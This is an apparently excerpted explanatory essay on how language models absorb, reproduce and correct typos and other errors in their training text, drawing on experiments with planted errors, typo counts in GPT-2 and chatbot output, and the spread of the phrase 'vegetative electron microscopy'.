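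How much a corrector should favour the original depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Say that changing a correct word is C times as bad as leaving a typo, and that p is the probability that the proposed correction is what the writer meant. The change is worthwhile only if p > C(1 − p), or equivalently p > C/(1 + C). At p = 0.75, a corrector should change "form" to "from" only if C is less than 3. With C = 10, it would need to be at least 91% sure. A search engine that offers "Did you mean...?" can use a low C, but someone correcting a contract or a list of patients probably shouldn't.

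Jurafsky and Martin describe practical systems that suggest a correction only if its log probability exceeds that of the original word by a set margin. Next-token prediction has no equivalent of this margin, because its loss includes no penalty for changing someone's text.

False corrections are a serious problem because most words are correct. Kernighan and colleagues' program avoided much of the problem by checking only words that another program had flagged, and even then the judges thought about a fifth of them were not errors. Wilcox-O'Hearn studied correction when any word might be an error. She replaced about one word in 200 in Wikipedia text with another real word that a single typo could produce. When her language model only had to choose between an original sentence and an altered one, it chose the original 94.9% of the time. But when the correction program had to find the errors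 itself, one setting detected 77% of them and changed more than four correct words for each error it detected. A more cautious setting changed far fewer correct words but detected only 41% of the errors.

Raising the error rate to one word in 20 increased the share of the first setting's changes that fell on real errors from 18% to 69%, mainly because there were more errors to find. Results on text full of typos are therefore a poor guide to how a corrector will perform on ordinary text. On the .com and .org pages, even a corrector that caught every misspelling would make more wrong changes than right ones if it changed more than about one in 2,600 correct words.

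Most of the false corrections changed rare words. Wilcox-O'Hearn's program changed the names "Riddle" to "Middle" and "Beatty" to "Beauty", and it repeatedly changed "engines" to "engine" in an article about jet engines. Modern models use context much better, but the Suzhou example involves the same mistake. Anyone who asks a model to proofread should therefore check its changes to names and technical terms, where a wrong change may still produce a fluent sentence.

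### Training on pairs of wrong and right text

A more direct way to teach correction is to train a model on pairs of texts, one with a typo and one with the intended wording. Next-token training on a page that reads "a letter form my sister" uses that phrase as the target, while training on pairs uses it as the input and "a letter from my sister" as the target. Both can use the same cross-entropy loss. *Semantic-Aware Data-Aided Channel Estimation with Large Language Models for MIMO Systems* (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to repair text garbled in radio transmission. The garbled text was in the prompt, which was left out of the loss, so training scored only the model's predictions of the corrected text.

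Before general-purpose chatbots were common, developers often built small models just to correct typos. Kuznetsov and Urdiales (2021), in *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, made one for the search function of HubSpot, a software company. They searched 94 million queries for pairs that the same user had typed close together and that differed by one slip, with one query at least 15 times as popular as the other. Further filtering left 195,000 pairs, too few to train a model that wouldn't overcorrect. They used the pairs to measure which characters people confuse and where in a query typos tend to occur. With these statistics, they added artificial typos to all 94 million queries and trained a model to undo them.

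In a shorter experiment, a model trained on these realistic typos corrected 57% of the typos in the original pairs, compared with 44% for a model trained on random ones. The statistics used to make the realistic typos came from the same pairs, which favoured the first model. Both models left about 96% of correct queries unchanged. Kuznetsov and Urdiales also trained two models on books, one with realistic typos and one with random ones. On a list of common misspellings from Wikipedia, the first led by only about two percentage points.

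The original queries that the model learned to restore also contained typos, fragments and gibberish. Kuznetsov and Urdiales found that this helped, because the model learned to return unfamiliar text unchanged and to fix only typos in common words. The search function also ignored any correction with a confidence score below 0.5, and changed 1.5% of queries in the end.

Training can also combine prediction and correction. *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings* (Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) did this for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model. One loss trained the embeddings to predict nearby words in 4.3 billion words of Wikipedia, and a second trained them to match 20 million artificial misspellings to the right words. On one test of word similarity, adding the second loss improved results for heavily misspelled words but worsened them for correctly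 spelled ones. On another test, with rarer words, giving the second loss a small weight improved both.

### Corrections in ordinary text

Next-token training can teach a model to correct typos if the training text contains typos followed immediately by their corrections, because the model then has to predict the corrected word.

Online chat contains some typos followed by their corrections. For *-repair in Online Discourse*, Collister (2010) collected more than 500,000 lines of chat from the game World of Warcraft. One player typed "when i run ot" and two seconds later "out*", with the asterisk marking a correction. Players also corrected each other, usually to tease. To predict "out*", a model has to find the typo in the previous line and infer the intended word. Collister doesn't estimate how common these repairs are, but notes that people who spot a typo before sending a message can delete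 it. These deletions don't appear in the text, so a model can't learn from them.

Edit histories contain many more corrections. Hagiwara and Mita (2019), in *GitHub Typo Corpus*, gathered about 353,000 edits from software projects on GitHub, such as changing "trys" to "tries", using only changes whose descriptions included the word "typo". In a sample checked by hand, about a third of the edits changed the meaning, and the rest corrected spelling, grammar or punctuation. Small language models trained on web text gave the corrected lines a higher probability on average than the originals, as we would expect from the noisy-channel account.

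Lichtarge, Alberti and colleagues collected 170 million before-and-after pairs from Wikipedia's edit history for *Corpora Generation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2019). Most of the edits did not correct grammar, and the researchers added some artificial spelling errors. A model trained on these pairs still learned to correct text by non-native writers of English. In a single pass, 60% of its changes were right, but it fixed only 19% of the errors. The researchers then let it make several passes, changing a sentence only when it scored the new version sufficiently higher than the unchanged one. It then fixed 25% of the errors, and 58% of its changes were right.

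A copy of a web page normally contains only the current version, so whether a language model learns from edit histories depends on whether its developers include them. ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, included them when it trained the base model described in *Seed-Coder* (2025). About 100 billion of the 6 trillion training tokens came from 74 million recorded changes to software projects. The model had to predict each change from a description of it and some of the project's files. Many of these changes add features or fix bugs, so typo corrections are probably a small part of them.

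In these examples, something usually signals that a correction is coming, such as an asterisk or a description containing "typo". A base model trained on them should learn to correct text after such a signal and to continue text as usual without one. Researchers can also create such text by adding mistakes followed by retractions. An instruction to fix the spelling also signals a correction, and a model can learn to follow it in post-training.

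## Experiments that train models on a known rate of errors

If the loss argument is right, a base model will write errors about as often as its training text contains them, and sampling at a low temperature will remove most of them. This is hard to check on ordinary models because nobody knows exactly how many typos a web-sized training collection contains or where they are. Several research groups have therefore trained models on text whose errors they inserted or counted themselves. Most of these errors are wrong digits, arithmetic steps or facts rather than typos, but they still let researchers directly compare the error rate in the training text with the rate in the model's output.

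### A grammar with deliberate mistakes

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented grammars whose sentences are long strings of the digits 1, 2 and 3. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with two or three others, more rules replace each of those, and after six rounds only digits remain, usually 200 to 350 of them. Most symbols have several possible rules, so one of the grammars has more than 10⁸⁰ sentences. Yet a random string almost never obeys the rules, and a program can check exactly whether one does.

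The models had the same design as the smallest GPT-2, with 86 million parameters, and each digit was one token. They trained on 4.9 billion tokens of newly generated sentences, so they could not succeed by memorizing.

Allen-Zhu and Li then corrupted a chosen share of the training sentences, from none to all of them. In one version, they replaced each digit with a random digit 15% of the time, like a slip on the keyboard. In another, they randomly replaced 10% of the symbols one round earlier, when each symbol still stood for a group of two or three digits, and then applied the rules as usual. This is more like writing the wrong word but spelling it correctly. In the last version, they changed 5% of the symbols at this same stage, but each symbol could only turn into one particular other symbol, as if the writer always confused the same two words.

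At temperature 1, a model given no context wrote corrupted strings about as often as they occurred in its training data. When given 50 correct digits, it mostly continued without mistakes. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced 15% of those 50 digits at random, the continuation always contained mistakes. They call this a "mode switch".

An ideal predictor would behave the same way. Suppose a tenth of the training sentences contain random digits. A third of the replacements presumably pick the digit that was already there, so about 10% of the digits in these sentences are wrong, and only about one corrupted sentence in 190 starts with 50 correct digits. A sentence that starts this way is therefore almost certainly clean. But a single digit that breaks the rules proves the sentence is corrupted, because clean sentences never contain one.

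The word "always" applies to whole continuations. At an error rate of 10%, a 200-digit continuation would contain about 20 errors, and the chance of it containing none would be less than one in a billion. So a model can make mistakes in every continuation of a corrupted beginning and still get most digits right.

Ordinary text should produce a much weaker switch, because careful writers also make typos. In the earlier example with careful and careless writers, one typo at the start of a text raised the expected error rate for the next word to only 3.4%. Allen-Zhu and Li do mention an informal observation that, at high temperature, Llama and GPT-3 tend to produce new grammar mistakes after prompts that contain some.

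### Reading through the mistakes

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether a model could continue a corrupted beginning as if it were correct. They gave the model the corrupted digits, attached its continuation to the original digits, and checked whether the result obeyed the grammar. Robust accuracy is the share of continuations that passed this check. To score well, a model has to infer enough about the original beginning to continue it, but it never has to write out the repaired digits. Robust accuracy therefore measures the ability to continue text despite errors rather than to correct them.

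| Errors in the training sentences | Robust accuracy at a low temperature |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Random digits | 79% |
| Random groups of digits | 82% |
| Groups always confused in the same way | 60% |

Models trained only on correct sentences did badly because their training never penalized them for a poor prediction after an error. When some training sentences contain mistakes, a model can reduce its loss by working out what should have been there, as in the earlier example of "a letter form my sister".

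Corrupting all of the training sentences instead of a tenth of them made little difference. Fixed confusions helped less than random errors, perhaps because they gave the model less variety to learn from and the test used random digits.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, so the gap between 79% and 82% could be due to chance. The gap between these figures and 30% is much larger, and Allen-Zhu and Li found the same pattern with other grammars and other shares of corrupted sentences.

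This suggests that typos in training text help a chatbot understand people who type carelessly. A model trained on text with every typo removed might spell well but have trouble understanding misspelled messages. In practice, no large web collection is that clean, and typos in a tenth of the sentences were enough in this experiment.

### How closely a model matches the error rate

The grammar experiment compares error rates only coarsely because it counts whole strings. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) makes a more precise comparison using 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appears twice in the training text, once with a correct worked solution and once with a solution that contains an error. A model that matched the training frequencies would give the two solutions equal probability.

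Krestnikov calculated the probability that a model assigned to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error-generating program could have written, an average of about 12 per problem. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the total probability, slightly more than its frequency in the training data. When every error of a given type followed one false rule, the correct solution's share was 49%, so the model did not favor it.

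Further tests had two or four random errors for each correct solution.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Correct solution's share of the training text | Share of the model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 20% | 36% |

The first row differs from 59% because this test included some problems that the main one left out. The model slightly underestimated the errors, giving the wrong solutions between 80% and 87% of the probability that their frequency would justify. If the same were true of typos, a base model sampled at temperature 1 would make slightly fewer keyboard slips than the people who wrote its training text, and about as many conventional misspellings. That is a big extrapolation, since errors made up at least half of the solutions here, while typos affect less than one word in a thousand on ordinary web pages.

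Smaller models did worse for a different reason. They made errors of their own as well as reproducing those in their training text. A model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct solution a probability of only 19% when half the solutions in training were wrong. Some of the remaining probability went to answers that never appeared in training. In a related test with no false solutions, a model of this size still gave the correct answer only 64%, whereas the 86-million-parameter model gave it almost 100%.

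It is not clear why the larger model favoured correct solutions. Krestnikov originally suspected that models prefer whichever set of answers has the shorter description, but two experiments designed to show this failed to do so. The preference did depend on whether the model could predict the error. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was about 55% to 57% when the errors were random, and 43% to 45% when a single digit in the problem determined which error would appear. The experiment can't show whether the model moved towards the errors or became less sure of the correct answer.

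Krestnikov also shows that a test can easily exaggerate a model's preference for correct text. Many studies compare the correct answer with one wrong answer and count how often the correct one is more probable. On a measure like this, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution the higher probability in 87% of cases, even though that solution had only 59% of the total probability. This happens because the model divides the rest among many possible errors, so each one looks unlikely.

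The same problem would affect a test that compared "doctor" with "doctro". There are about a hundred ways to mistype "doctor", so a model could give "doctro" a tiny probability and still misspell the word as often as people do. To measure the model's typo rate, you would have to add up the probabilities of all the misspellings or count the misspellings in a large sample of its output.

### Lowering the temperature

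*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tests how temperature affects the output of a model trained on data with a very high error rate. The researchers created a large set of facts about fictional people and places and simulated experts who each believed some of them. For each of the rest, an expert believed a random falsehood of the same type, such as the wrong country. The researchers then trained a copy of GPT-2 on 10 million short paragraphs in which the experts stated their beliefs.

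At temperature 1, the model's accuracy was close to that of a single expert. With greedy decoding, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, even though each expert was right only 20% of the time. On a typical question, about 20 of the experts give the correct answer. The other 80 give many different wrong answers, so few of these come from more than one or two experts.

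The number of experts determines how widely the errors are scattered. With only one expert, the most common answer is that expert's answer, right or wrong. With five, typically one expert is right and the other four give different wrong answers, so no answer has a majority. A common word is more like the case with 100 experts, and a rare surname is more like the case with five.

The chess models of Zhang and colleagues, when run at a low temperature, played better than any of the people they learned from. To find where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the model with a rating cutoff of 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001. At each turn, they compared the move it made with moves it might have made at temperature 1, using the chess program Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

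The low temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of this gain came from a few positions where the change was large. In an ordinary position, the players' most common move was about as good as their other moves, so the model's choice made little difference. In a critical position, some players blundered, and a low temperature kept the model from copying them. Typos should follow the same pattern, with the model writing most words the same way at either temperature.

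At a low temperature, the model's moves matched Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, up from 23%, but this could not give it skill that the players lacked. Spelling is an easier case because most writers already know the correct spelling, at least for common words.

### Mistakes followed by corrections

In the experiments so far, the training text did not identify errors as errors. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) added this information in *Physics of Language Models*, a later part of the same series. They used artificial school mathematics problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in a film studio. A solution computes one quantity per sentence, and the typical mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the others it depends on.

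Ye and colleagues inserted false starts into correct solutions. Each false start was a sentence naming a quantity that could not yet be computed, followed by a special "back" token that retracted the sentence. At a retry rate of 0.5, there was a 50% chance of a false start before each correct step, and a 50% chance of another after each false start, for an average of one false start per correct step. At a rate of 0.2, the average was one for every four correct steps.

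The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations, and the hardest test in this group required 23. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those whose text contained more false starts trained on fewer problems. The table gives accuracy on the hardest test for problems that state the question first. "Masked" means the researchers left the false starts out of the loss, so training did not reward the model for predicting them.

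| Retry rate in training | Accuracy, false starts included in the loss | Accuracy, false starts masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | |
| 0.05 | 79% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 93% |

Training on text full of mistakes produced more accurate models than training on correct text. Masking helped a little on this test at the lower rates, but made almost no difference across all the tests. A model could learn to predict the mistakes and still solve more problems, because it also learned what to do after one.

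The models also made far fewer false starts than their training text contained. At a retry rate of 0.2, even long solutions contained fewer than 0.3 false starts on average, whereas a 15-step solution in the training text would have had nearly four. At a rate of 0.5, long solutions averaged between two and four, compared with about 15 in a 15-step training solution, and masking reduced that average.

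This seems to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models wrote errors as often as they had seen them. The difference comes from the temperature and from how many forms an error can take. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a step has two correct options and eight wrong ones. If half of all attempts are wrong, each correct option has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce a wrong step half the time, while greedy decoding would always produce a correct one. Ye and colleagues chose likely continuations, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li found the mode switch at temperature 1. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also wrote mostly correct strings at low temperatures, even when every training sentence had been corrupted.

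The same example suggests why false starts didn't disappear when the error rate was 0.5. Near the end of a solution, there may be only one quantity that is ready to compute and one that isn't. Each then has a probability of 50%, so a low temperature doesn't favor either one.

### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

Ye and colleagues also examined models trained only on correct solutions. Right after a model named a quantity, they used a simple classifier to read from its internal state whether that quantity was ready to be computed. The classifier was 99% accurate, and preparing it required only a tiny adjustment to the model. In this sense, the models had learned to detect errors almost entirely through ordinary training.

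The 99% figure overstates how well the classifier detects the model's mistakes, because it covers all quantities, not only the mistaken ones. When the model had made a mistake, the classifier detected it only about 60% of the time. Similarly, a spelling checker that approved every word on an ordinary web page would be more than 99.9% accurate but would find no typos.

To test whether detecting mistakes was enough, the researchers let the model return to the end of the previous sentence and try again whenever the classifier detected a mistake. On one version of the hardest test, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, while training on false starts and corrections raised it to about 95%. A perfect detector would have helped considerably more. Retrying also depends on luck, because the model draws another sample with no new information about which step is right.

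Next, they tried to teach an already trained model to correct errors by fine-tuning it with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a relatively small number of additional ones. The original model had an average accuracy of 91.8% over all tests. After LoRA training on solutions with a retry rate of 0.2, the average ranged from 85.2% to 92.9%, depending on the number of additional parameters and whether the false starts were masked. A model trained on such solutions from the beginning reached 96.2%. Updating all the original model's parameters raised its average to 96.9%, but this took as much training as the model had originally received.

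Ye and colleagues suggest that correction is harder to add because the model has to revise its internal calculations to find a different next step, but they didn't test this explanation. It may not apply to ordinary typos, where the right alternative is often easy to find. The work on Chinese spelling showed that a base model's probabilities can identify the intended word without any training on corrections. I therefore expect it to be easier to teach a base model to fix spelling than to recover from a wrong step in mathematics.

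Producing realistic false starts requires knowing which quantities are ready, so Ye and colleagues also tried an easier method. They inserted a quantity from later in the solution as a false start, without checking whether it really was too early for it. Average accuracy was 95.5% at a retry rate of 0.1 and 95.1% at 0.2, but fell to 74.6% at 0.5. Some of the supposed mistakes were correct steps, so the model was also trained to take back correct work. Collections of typo corrections often contain changes that didn't correct anything, and a proofreader that learned from those changes would have the same problem.

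### Random noise in ordinary text

A few experiments have added noise to natural language rather than to artificial problems. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models of GPT-2's size on 8 billion tokens of web text to which they had added random tokens. This noise was complete gibberish, like the text of a web page that a computer has decoded incorrectly. When 5% of the data was noise, the loss on clean text rose by only 0.2%. At 20%, it rose by about 1%. Average accuracy on four text classification tests was essentially the same at every noise level.

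The damage was small because the model could tell the two kinds of text apart. Ru and colleagues' mathematical explanation assumes that clean and noisy texts never begin the same way. The model can then learn to predict random tokens after random tokens without changing what it predicts after English. Text with typos doesn't fit this assumption, since "The doctro will see you now" is ordinary English apart from one word. The result makes it plausible that a model can keep badly scanned pages separate from the rest of its training text, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a stray typo in a good paragraph.

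Noise inside good documents can do more damage. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens between the tokens of clean documents and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. Some runs diverged, meaning the loss rose and stayed high. No runs on clean text diverged, even with 20 different random starts for each setting.

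Training diverged more often with more noise, in models with more layers, and when the noise consisted of only a few different tokens. At worst, 15% of the runs of a 35-layer model diverged when 5% of the tokens were noise. That is more than a hundred times the rate of misspelled words on the .com and .org pages, and a typo, unlike a random token, usually contains information about the intended word. These results are therefore no reason to think that typos make training unstable, but they do show that a small effect in models of GPT-2's size may not stay small in larger ones.

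In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it makes a prediction, to see how much models relied on corrupted tokens at positions that were also corrupted. They hypothesize that models trained on noisy text learn to treat noise as a pattern and use earlier noise to predict later noise, which they call "noise self-modeling".

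If the noise tokens are random and independent, an earlier one doesn't help predict which token will come next, but it does suggest that more noise is coming. This is the same kind of inference as the mode switch in the grammar experiment. Guo and colleagues weakened the habit by briefly training a model on artificial sequences before training it on language. A model with a billion parameters then needed 49% less text to reach the same loss when 15% of its training sequences were noise. The difference in attention was absent at the start of language training and developed gradually, so the earlier training on artificial sequences seems to have changed what the model learned from noisy text.

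### From artificial errors to typos

Errors affect the loss much more in these experiments than typos do in web text. In the grammar sentences with random digits, about one digit in ten is wrong. If a model gave wrong digits a tenth of their true probability in those sentences, its loss would rise by about 0.14 nats per digit. The same mistake about typos on the .com and .org pages would raise it by only 0.0005 nats per word, almost 300 times less. A model that learns the error rate of the digits may therefore not learn the rate of typos. Badly scanned books, in which more than one word in a hundred may be corrupted, are closer to these experiments.

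Artificial errors also tend to be easy for the model to write. A wrong digit is a single token that the model has seen billions of times, and a random one is equally likely to be any of the three. The grammar experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model can learn the letter patterns behind a typo such as "doctro".

Researchers could test this more directly by adding keyboard slips and conventional misspellings to clean prose at known rates, then training several base models on the resulting text. They could then count both types of error in the models' output at different temperatures, after clean contexts and after contexts with typos. None of the experiments described here did this with spelling.

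The rates would have to be higher than on ordinary web pages to keep the counting manageable. At 3.8 errors per 10,000 words, a million words of output would contain about 380 misspellings, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. At a rate of 1%, 40,000 words would give the same precision.

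## Errors found in the output of models trained on real text

Researchers can also look for typos in the output of ordinary models. The results are harder to interpret than those of experiments with planted errors, because companies rarely let outsiders search the training text. OpenAI made an exception for GPT-2, which it released in 2019, so researchers could count typos in unusual detail.

### New misspellings in GPT-2's output

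McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, studied whether GPT-2 could write words that were not in its training text. It can, because it builds many words from smaller tokens. The training text consisted of 7.7 billion words from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers had the largest version of GPT-2 continue the beginnings of real web pages, then picked out every word in its output that never occurred in the training text. One of them sorted these words by hand.

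Many were names, numbers, compounds or pieces of computer code, but 754 were typographical errors. Of these, 706 involved spacing or punctuation, as in "plastic.Here", and some of those came from the program that split the output into words rather than from GPT-2. The remaining 48 were misspelled words, such as "efforteless" and "oceansic".

The researchers pooled output from four lengths of prompt. If each length had 1,000 prompts, the total was about 4 million words, and the 48 new misspellings amount to one in every 83,000 words. On the .com and .org pages that Flachs and colleagues checked, about one word in 2,600 was misspelled. The GPT-2 count left out every misspelling that appeared in the training text, so the difference doesn't mean that GPT-2 spells 30 times better than the web. A common misspelling such as "recieve" would not have been counted, however often GPT-2 wrote it.

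Even many keyboard slips would not have counted. If "doctor" makes up one word in 10,000, it occurs about 770,000 times in 7.7 billion words. At the error rate of the .com and .org pages, "doctro" would occur about three times, enough to exclude it.

The count is therefore very weak evidence of how often GPT-2 reproduces typos, but it does show that a model can produce misspellings that were not in its training data. "Oceansic" looks like "oceans" with "-ic" attached, a mistake a typist would be unlikely to make. McCoy and colleagues also found "752th", "watchmakers's" and "headswaters", which they classed as faulty word formation rather than typos. These resemble the errors of Krestnikov's smaller models, which assigned some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training.

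The researchers also applied the same procedure to the text that people had written after each prompt. They report far more typos there but don't give the number. This comparison is fairer because it excludes known misspellings from both sets of text. New words of all kinds were equally common in both, at 22 per 10,000 words.

McCoy and colleagues conjecture that people make more typos than models because people write one character at a time, which gives them more chances to make a mistake than a model that writes whole words or large pieces of words. But the number of chances can't be the full explanation, because a model with the right probabilities would write "doctro" as often as it appears in the training text, whether it wrote the word in one piece or letter by letter. Larger units could still matter if they make the probabilities of typos harder to learn.

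The sampling method may explain much of the gap. At each step, GPT-2 could pick only from the 40 most probable tokens. After "The", far more than 40 ordinary words are possible, so "doc" as the start of "doctro" would probably not be among them. A misspelling is more likely to be available partway through a word, where there are fewer sensible ways to continue. Both published examples fit this, since they begin like the right word and go wrong later. McCoy and colleagues tried other sampling settings for other purposes, but sorted the new words only for this setting.

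The count of errors is also incomplete for names, because readers usually can't tell whether an unfamiliar name is misspelled or invented. The output contained 1,499 new names. One of them, "Ahmet Davutoiu", looks like a damaged version of Ahmet Davutoğlu, a former prime minister of Turkey, but the researchers listed it as a new surname.

### Spelling in chatbot output

Newer error counts mostly cover post-trained models. *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues, 2024) compares advice from 1,085 people with 1,421 pieces of advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all addressed to a friend with relationship problems. A spelling checker found 0.77 mistakes per 100 words in the people's advice and 0.12 in the models'.

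On the scale used earlier, these rates are 77 per 10,000 words for people and 12 for models. The checker presumably flagged some correct words, such as unusual names. If it did so equally often in both groups, at least 65 of the people's 77 flagged words were real mistakes, while the models' true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 12. Some of the instructions also asked the writer to seem human, so a model could have misspelled a word on purpose.

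The difference between people and chatbots doesn't show that post-training removed typos. The people in this study were typing quick advice for a small payment, and their error rate was close to the 68 errors per 10,000 words that Flachs and colleagues found in Yahoo Answers posts. A base model that matched ordinary .com pages would make only about 4 errors per 10,000 words, so it would also make far fewer than these people did.

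*Who Wrote This?* (2024) reports a similar difference in grammar. GPT-4o marked the errors in news and fiction written by people and by four chatbots, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. It typically marked 10 to 30 errors in each human text and 0 to 10, often close to none, in each chatbot text. Using a chatbot as the judge may have widened the gap, since it could be less likely to correct prose that resembles its own.

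A more informative comparison uses the same model before and after additional training on informal text. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) asked chatbots to write tweets on controversial topics, then fine-tuned them on up to 2,000 real tweets about other topics and asked again. They used a spelling checker to measure the rate of typos and nonstandard spellings in each set of tweets, apparently as a share of words.

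| Writer | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0084 | 0.019 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0063 | 0.016 |
| People | 0.017 | |

After fine-tuning on two thousand real tweets, both models wrote nonstandard spellings about as often as people do. At the human rate, that many tweets, perhaps 50,000 words, would contain fewer than a thousand nonstandard spellings, which is too few to teach a model most of the ways people misspell words. It seems more likely that the models had learned many of these spellings earlier and that fine-tuning made them more probable again.

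The chatbots also almost never swore before fine-tuning. Afterwards they swore at nearly the same rate as the people, even though the training tweets had passed OpenAI's content filter. Dawkins and colleagues also noticed that people often leave the apostrophe out of words like "can't". Some writers do this by mistake and others out of habit, and a spelling checker can't distinguish between the two.

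These results suggest that how well a chatbot spells depends partly on the style of the text it was recently trained on. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer messages, old emails or support tickets should check whether the model has started to copy their spelling.

None of these studies compares the spelling of a base model with that of the assistant built from it. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares base models and assistants on style, using features of vocabulary and grammar. A base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human writing overall, and an older base model from OpenAI also did well. This result may not extend to typos, since a model could match people's grammar without matching their typing mistakes. Newer base models may also make fewer typos because their training text contains more writing by chatbots.

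### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Some errors contain only correctly spelled words. In 2022, a Russian chemist who looks for fraudulent research noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a scientific paper. No such technique exists, and the usual term is scanning electron microscopy, which produces an image by moving a beam of electrons across a sample.

Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports a possible origin for the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", suggested by Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who also investigates scientific fraud. A 1959 biology article has two columns, with "vegetative" on the left directly opposite "electron microscopy" on the right, so software that read straight across the page would have joined them. Magazinov guessed that a language model had learned the phrase from the faulty scan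 and that people had then used the model's text in papers.

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) identifies a second source of "vegetative electron microscopy". The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the English phrase in captions and abstracts, apparently because of a translation error. These papers used it where a reader would expect "scanning electron microscopy", whereas the scan had put it in the middle of a jumbled page. Both papers appeared before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so the phrase could enter the scientific literature without a language model.

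The researchers tested which models had learned the error by having each one continue short passages from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while GPT-2 and BERT, an older model from Google, did not. The researchers also found the error in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so post-training had not removed it. Those two models date from 2024, and the published tests don't cover any from 2026.

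By April 2025, the phrase had appeared in 22 papers. One publisher corrected it to "scanning electron microscopy". Another, Elsevier, first defended it as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" but later issued a correction. Each word is spelled correctly and belongs in a biology paper, so a spelling checker doesn't flag the phrase, and even an editor could read a meaning into it.

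### Why this error survived

Sampling at a low temperature removes scattered typos like "doctro" because the correct word is far more probable in the same place. It may not remove the three wrong words when a model continues a passage from the faulty scan, because every copy of the scan contains them and the model may never have seen a correct version of the passage.

A screenshot published by Snoswell and colleagues gives a rough idea of the probabilities. In one test of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a post-trained successor to GPT-3, the nonsense phrase was 2.2 times as probable as the next option. Sampling at temperature 1 would therefore produce it at most 69% of the time. Lowering the temperature, which people do to avoid unlikely mistakes, would make this one more common. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio rises to 4.8 to 1, and greedy decoding would produce the phrase every time.

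The context in this test strongly favoured the error. In ordinary descriptions of laboratory methods, "scanning electron microscopy" is far more common, so a model should normally choose it. The test shows that a model can reproduce the erroneous phrase in some contexts, but not how often it would do so for someone writing a new paper.

Checking a phrase with a second model may not expose an error. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* notes that many companies train on Common Crawl, which could explain why models from both OpenAI and Anthropic produced the phrase. Agreement between two such models is weak evidence that a technical term exists, because both may have learned it from the same page. Comparing models would still catch keyboard slips, since two models would rarely make the same one.

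Models may also spread the error through text that later models learn from. Suppose a model gives the phrase a probability of 60% in some context. With greedy decoding, it would produce the phrase every time in that context, so training text that included this output would overstate how often people had made the error. Removing the phrase from training text is difficult because, as Snoswell and colleagues point out, a filter that deletes every page containing it would also delete the articles that explain why it is nonsense.

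### Tracing the phrase to the training text

Snoswell and colleagues compared what was publicly known about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. They could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper. They did not find the page from which GPT-3 learned the phrase.

The difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. GPT-3's training text included Common Crawl, while GPT-2's came from pages linked on Reddit. But GPT-3 is also more than a hundred times larger, and larger models can generally memorize more of their training text. The phrase might have been in GPT-2's training text without GPT-2 learning it. Anyone with access to both models' training text could check by searching for the phrase.

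Completing a passage doesn't prove that a model trained on it. Under a common definition, a text counts as part of the training data if it shares a long enough run of words with something in the collection. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found that models could complete texts word for word that were not in the training data by this definition. A three-word phrase is much easier to produce without having seen it than a long passage, but chance is a poor explanation when a model consistently produces a phrase this odd.

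Intuition is an unreliable guide to which errors appear in a model's training data. McCoy and colleagues searched GPT-2's training text and found the wrong regular form of all 92 basic irregular verbs, including forms that seem unlikely on an ordinary web page, such as "becomed" and "teached". Even a search can be inconclusive. When they looked for variants of "752th" with different spacing and punctuation, they found too many possible matches to check.

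Snoswell and colleagues' method also requires knowing the error in advance. A chemist noticed "vegetative electron microscopy" because it sounded absurd. A wrongly scanned number or a wrong but plausible drug name could be just as firmly fixed in a model without anyone thinking to test for it.

### Models trained on old books

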